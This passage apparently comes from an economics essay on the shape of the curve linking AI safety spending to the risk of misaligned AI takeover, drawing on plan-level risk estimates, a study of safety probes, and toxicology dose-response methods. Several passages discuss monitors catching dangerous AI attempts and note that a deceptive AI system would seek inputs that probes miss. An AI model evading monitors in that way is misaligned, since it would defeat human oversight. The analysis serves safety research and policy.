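| E | None | 75% | 21% | Undefined | 75% |
| C | 4.2 months | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 21 months | 13% | 17% | 12% | 12% |
| A | 120 months | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

An exponential curve fits the estimates badly. In the estimates, the first four months of work cut the risk from 75% to 20%, while the almost ten extra years between Plan C and Plan A cut it only from 20% to 7%. An exponential that falls so slowly over those ten years would hardly fall in the first four months. Adding a floor at 7% does not help, because a curve that falls fast enough at first would already have reached 7% under Plan B.

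A power law with an elasticity of about 0.31 fits Plans A to C well, and the averaged exponential also fits Plan E. But the averaged exponential reaches Plan D's 45% after only about eight days of lead, which is hard to take literally. The difference between Plans E and D is mostly whether anyone inside the company is working on the problem, and lead time doesn't measure that.

The wide ranges for lead time also leave ζ uncertain. At the midpoints of those ranges, the elasticity is 0.27 between Plans C and B and 0.35 between Plans B and A, which makes ζ about 0.16. If Plan C means two months and Plan B three years, ζ is about 0.6. If Plan C means nine months and Plan B one year, ζ is about −1.3. The estimates are evidence against a pure exponential, but they don't show whether the elasticity rises or falls with effort.

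Effort in these plans is also measured in lead time rather than money. Gaining lead time means delaying products and using up political capital, and nobody has estimated the monetary cost of a month of it. The elasticity with respect to money would also be 0.31 if that cost rose in proportion to lead time, but half that if it rose with the square of lead time. The curve would be a power law in either case, but the size of the best budget would change a great deal.

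The plans also differ in more than effort. Ten years of cooperation between the United States and China would mean less racing and less secrecy, and some of the fall in risk to 7% must come from that. Governments may be more likely to cooperate in worlds where the danger has become obvious, which would make the risk under Plan A differ from the risk a planner could reach by choosing Plan A today.

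Newer estimates show how much these other differences matter. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Eli Lifland's figures for a similar list of plans in the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, which Greenblatt co-wrote. The list adds a Plan C+, in which domestic regulation provides extra time. Lifland estimates how long the takeoff lasts, from the automation of coding to AI that could take over, and the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI.

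| Plan | Length of takeoff | Risk of misaligned takeover | Elasticity from the plan above |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, race | About 1 year | 75% | |
| C, the leader spends some of its lead | About 1.1 years | 60% | 2.3 |
| C+, domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 55% | 0.28 |
| B, sabotage of China's programme | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 0.19 |
| A, verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 28% | 0.66 |

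The risks are 100% minus Lifland's estimates, and the elasticities are calculated from them, counting Plan B as 2.5 years. Rounding alone could change the first elasticity a lot. But the elasticity falls and then rises again, which doesn't happen on any of the curves compared here. A more likely explanation than the shape of the risk curve is that each plan changes who is in charge and what they care about, as well as how long they have.

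Lifland and Greenblatt both put the risk at 75% under their lowest-effort plan, though Lifland's version still spends at least 1% of resources on safety. Under Plan A, Lifland puts the risk at 28%, four times Greenblatt's 7%. Hamamoto notes that Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures. Two people who work together can apparently agree about the risk at low effort but disagree widely about how much a large effort would reduce it, and the best budget depends on the size of that reduction.

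No published survey appears to include estimates of the risk at more than one safety budget. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers a survey from May and June 2026 with nearly the right design. For many questions, forecasters considered specific scenarios for AI progress, so the organisers could partly isolate the risk added by rapid progress. The same method would work with safety budgets in place of scenarios.

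Such a survey should ask about a tenfold budget increase as well as a small one. A question about doubling the budget would separate the exponential from the power law as well as the tenfold question only if experts' errors were about 22 times smaller. The survey should also ask how much risk would remain with unlimited money, the most direct question about a floor. It should state budgets in dollars and specify what they pay for, because experts who imagine different programmes would be describing different curves.

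### Measured returns to safety work

Experiments can measure the returns to some kinds of safety work over a much wider range than surveys can. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) does this for probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations and flag false or harmful text. Training a probe requires labelled examples, so the number of labels measures effort.

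Wu and Wei built six datasets covering false statements, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection. Each consists of pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label, so a probe can't succeed by detecting the topic. They trained two types of probe on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels, and repeated each combination three times. They measured error as the chance that a probe scores a random harmless example as more harmful than a random harmful one, so guessing gives an error of 0.5.

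The error falls from 0.5 towards a floor as labels increase. The question for the risk curve is how quickly the gap above the floor closes. On an exponential, the fraction of the gap that remains after D labels is e^(−D/D₀). On the Hill function, which comes from biochemistry, it is

D₀/(D + D₀).

Wu and Wei compared four one-parameter functions in ten settings, fitting each function separately to each model. The settings were the false-statement task in all five model families and the other five tasks in one family. The Hill function fitted best in nine settings, and the exponential fitted best in the other, sycophancy. The typical error was 0.018 for the Hill function and 0.030 for the exponential. In the median setting, two functions with an extra parameter fitted more closely than the Hill function.

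The Hill function is the averaged exponential with a shape of 1, so it has a power-law tail. If a Hill function and an exponential both leave half the gap at some number of labels, twice as many labels leave 33% of the gap on the Hill function and 25% on the exponential. Ten times as many leave 9% and 0.1%. Data that span a factor of more than 30,000 in labels make it easy to see which curve is closer. Manifund's totals for philanthropic spending on AI safety differ by a factor of only about three between 2025 and 2026.

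One of the two-parameter versions raises D and D₀ to a power g, which turns the Hill function into the logistic in log spending. This curve is S-shaped in labels only when g is above 1. When all the models in a setting share one value of g, the fitted values run from 0.37 to 1.33. Sycophancy is the only one of the ten settings where g is clearly above 1 and the curve is therefore S-shaped in labels.

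The experiment also has a clear error floor that more labels cannot lower. On the false-statement task with a million labels, the error is 0.18 for the smallest model in the main family and 0.056 for the largest. Doubling the model's size lowers the floor by about 14%. A laboratory that studied only the smallest model would have concluded that almost a fifth of the pairs were impossible for any probe to judge correctly.

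Extrapolation is difficult even here. Wu and Wei fitted their formula to results with up to 100,000 labels and used it to predict the results with a million. For the type of probe that performs better with many labels, the prediction was within 0.02 of the actual result in only 52% of cases. A miss of 0.02 is fairly large when the errors being predicted are often around 0.1, and a tenfold extrapolation is modest by the standards of safety budgets.

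A probe's error and the risk of catastrophe can fall along curves of different shapes. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous attempts and better training cuts this to 5%. If a catastrophe requires an attempt to get past five independent monitors that all improve in this way, the risk falls by a factor of 32. If it requires only one success in a hundred independent attempts against a single monitor, the same improvement lowers the risk only from almost 100% to 99.4%.

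The test examples are also a fixed set, mostly from public sources, while a determined attacker or a deceptive AI system would look for inputs that a probe misses. And a probe's warnings can't prevent anything unless the company acts on them. The study is better evidence about the shape of returns within one technical programme than about any part of r(s). But it gives some reason to doubt the exponential as a default, because the exponential fits poorly in a case where researchers could check it.

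### Cancer risk at low doses

Toxicologists have had to extrapolate from matched curves for decades. To test whether a chemical causes cancer, they give animals high doses, because a group of fifty animals can't reveal a risk of one in a million. But regulators need to know the risk at doses hundreds or thousands of times lower.

Several standard curves fit the same animal data. The one-hit curve assumes that each small amount of the chemical has an independent chance of starting a tumour, so the chance of staying tumour-free falls exponentially with dose. The log-probit curve assumes that each animal has its own threshold dose and that the logarithms of these doses are normally distributed. The log-logistic curve uses a logistic distribution instead. The three curves in the next table agree at the dose that gives half the animals tumours and at a quarter of that dose.

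| Dose, relative to the dose that gives half the animals tumours | One-hit | Log-logistic | Log-probit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 29% | 30% | 31% |
| 1/4 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 1/8 | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| 1/100 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| Dose with a one-in-a-million risk | 1/693,000 | 1/97,000 | 1/730 |

No ordinary experiment could distinguish these curves in the first four rows. Yet the "safe" dose is about 950 times as large on the log-probit curve as on the one-hit curve. An advisory committee to the US Food and Drug Administration published a very similar comparison in 1971.

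Larger experiments helped less than one might hope. In the 1970s, the US National Center for Toxicological Research gave a known carcinogen to about 24,000 mice to measure effects as small as 1%, which is still ten thousand times larger than a one-in-a-million risk. Liver tumours increased roughly in proportion to the dose, while bladder tumours stayed rare until the dose was high, so the same chemical had two differently shaped curves in the same animals.

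American regulators eventually stopped relying on the fitted curve beyond the data. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's 2005 guidelines for carcinogens, assessors use a curve only to find a dose near the bottom of the observed range, often the dose that gives 10% of animals tumours. From there they draw a straight line to zero, unless they understand how the chemical causes cancer well enough to justify something else. In the example above, the 10% dose is between 0.15 and 0.17 on all three curves, so the safe doses calculated from the straight lines differ by about 11% instead of a factor of 950.

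Assuming a straight line makes assessments consistent, but not necessarily correct. Regulators accept it because it usually errs on the side of safety. If the true risk at low doses is lower than the line implies, people are exposed to less of the chemical than they could safely tolerate, which regulators prefer to exposing them to too much.

A safety budget has no such default, since neither the exponential nor the power law is always the cautious choice. Toxicologists also know where their curve ends, since a dose of zero adds no risk, but an economist who extrapolates to large safety budgets doesn't, because the end depends on the floor. Like the regulators, the economist can still separate two steps, first reporting what the evidence implies near the budgets it covers, then stating the assumption that takes the curve further. Readers can then see how much of the answer comes from each.

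### Learning from staged increases

We cannot identify the risk curve by observing catastrophes, though other data might help. No catastrophe of this kind has happened, which is compatible with every curve in the table, and one that killed everyone would leave nobody to record it. Toxicologists have more direct evidence because they can observe the tumours whose risk they estimate.

Larger budgets would also change outcomes that researchers can observe, although the objection is right about catastrophe itself. Researchers could measure how often attacks get past a company's monitors, how many deliberately planted flaws auditors find in a test model, or how often AI agents break rules in realistic trials. If society raised spending in stages and measured such outcomes at each stage, researchers could estimate the elasticity several times and see whether it was rising.

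Suppose one of these outcomes followed the same curve as the risk. On the benchmark power law, every doubling of spending would lower it by about 7%. On the exponential, the first three doublings would lower it by about 10%, 18% and 33%. On the exponential with a floor, they would lower it by 9%, 14% and 17%, and a fourth would lower it by only 12%. The first doubling would do little to distinguish the curves, but the exponential would be clear by the third and the floor by the fourth.

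Raising the budget in stages would also lead to much less regret than postponing any increase until the curve is known, and would yield the same information. Spending ten times as much as today would cost the United States about $17 billion more a year. Even if society then stayed at that level for the whole decade, its regret would be 2.1% of consumption a year under the power law and 6.8% under the exponential. At today's budget, those figures would be 5.7% and 17.4%.

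The measurements would be hard to interpret. AI systems grow more capable from one stage to the next, so incidents could become more frequent even while safety work was succeeding. Funders could reduce this problem by giving several teams different budgets for the same task on the same model at the same time. Training people also takes years, so measuring too soon after a budget increase would make returns seem to diminish faster than they do.

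As with the monitors above, inferring the risk of catastrophe from observed outcomes is harder. Curvature in an intermediate outcome is evidence about curvature in the risk only if researchers have a model of how failures combine. That model needs its own evidence, such as how often different safeguards fail on the same cases.

Staged increases would also be slow to reveal a threshold. In the earlier example where another dollar of safety spending buys only 72 cents' worth of safety, a tenfold increase would bring spending to 1% of consumption, or about $190 billion a year. The risk would then be 0.96% if the curve is exponential and 0.95% if it is the logistic whose best budget is 7.0% of consumption. A planner would have to spend several times more to see a clear difference, with almost no evidence from the earlier stages that the extra spending would work.
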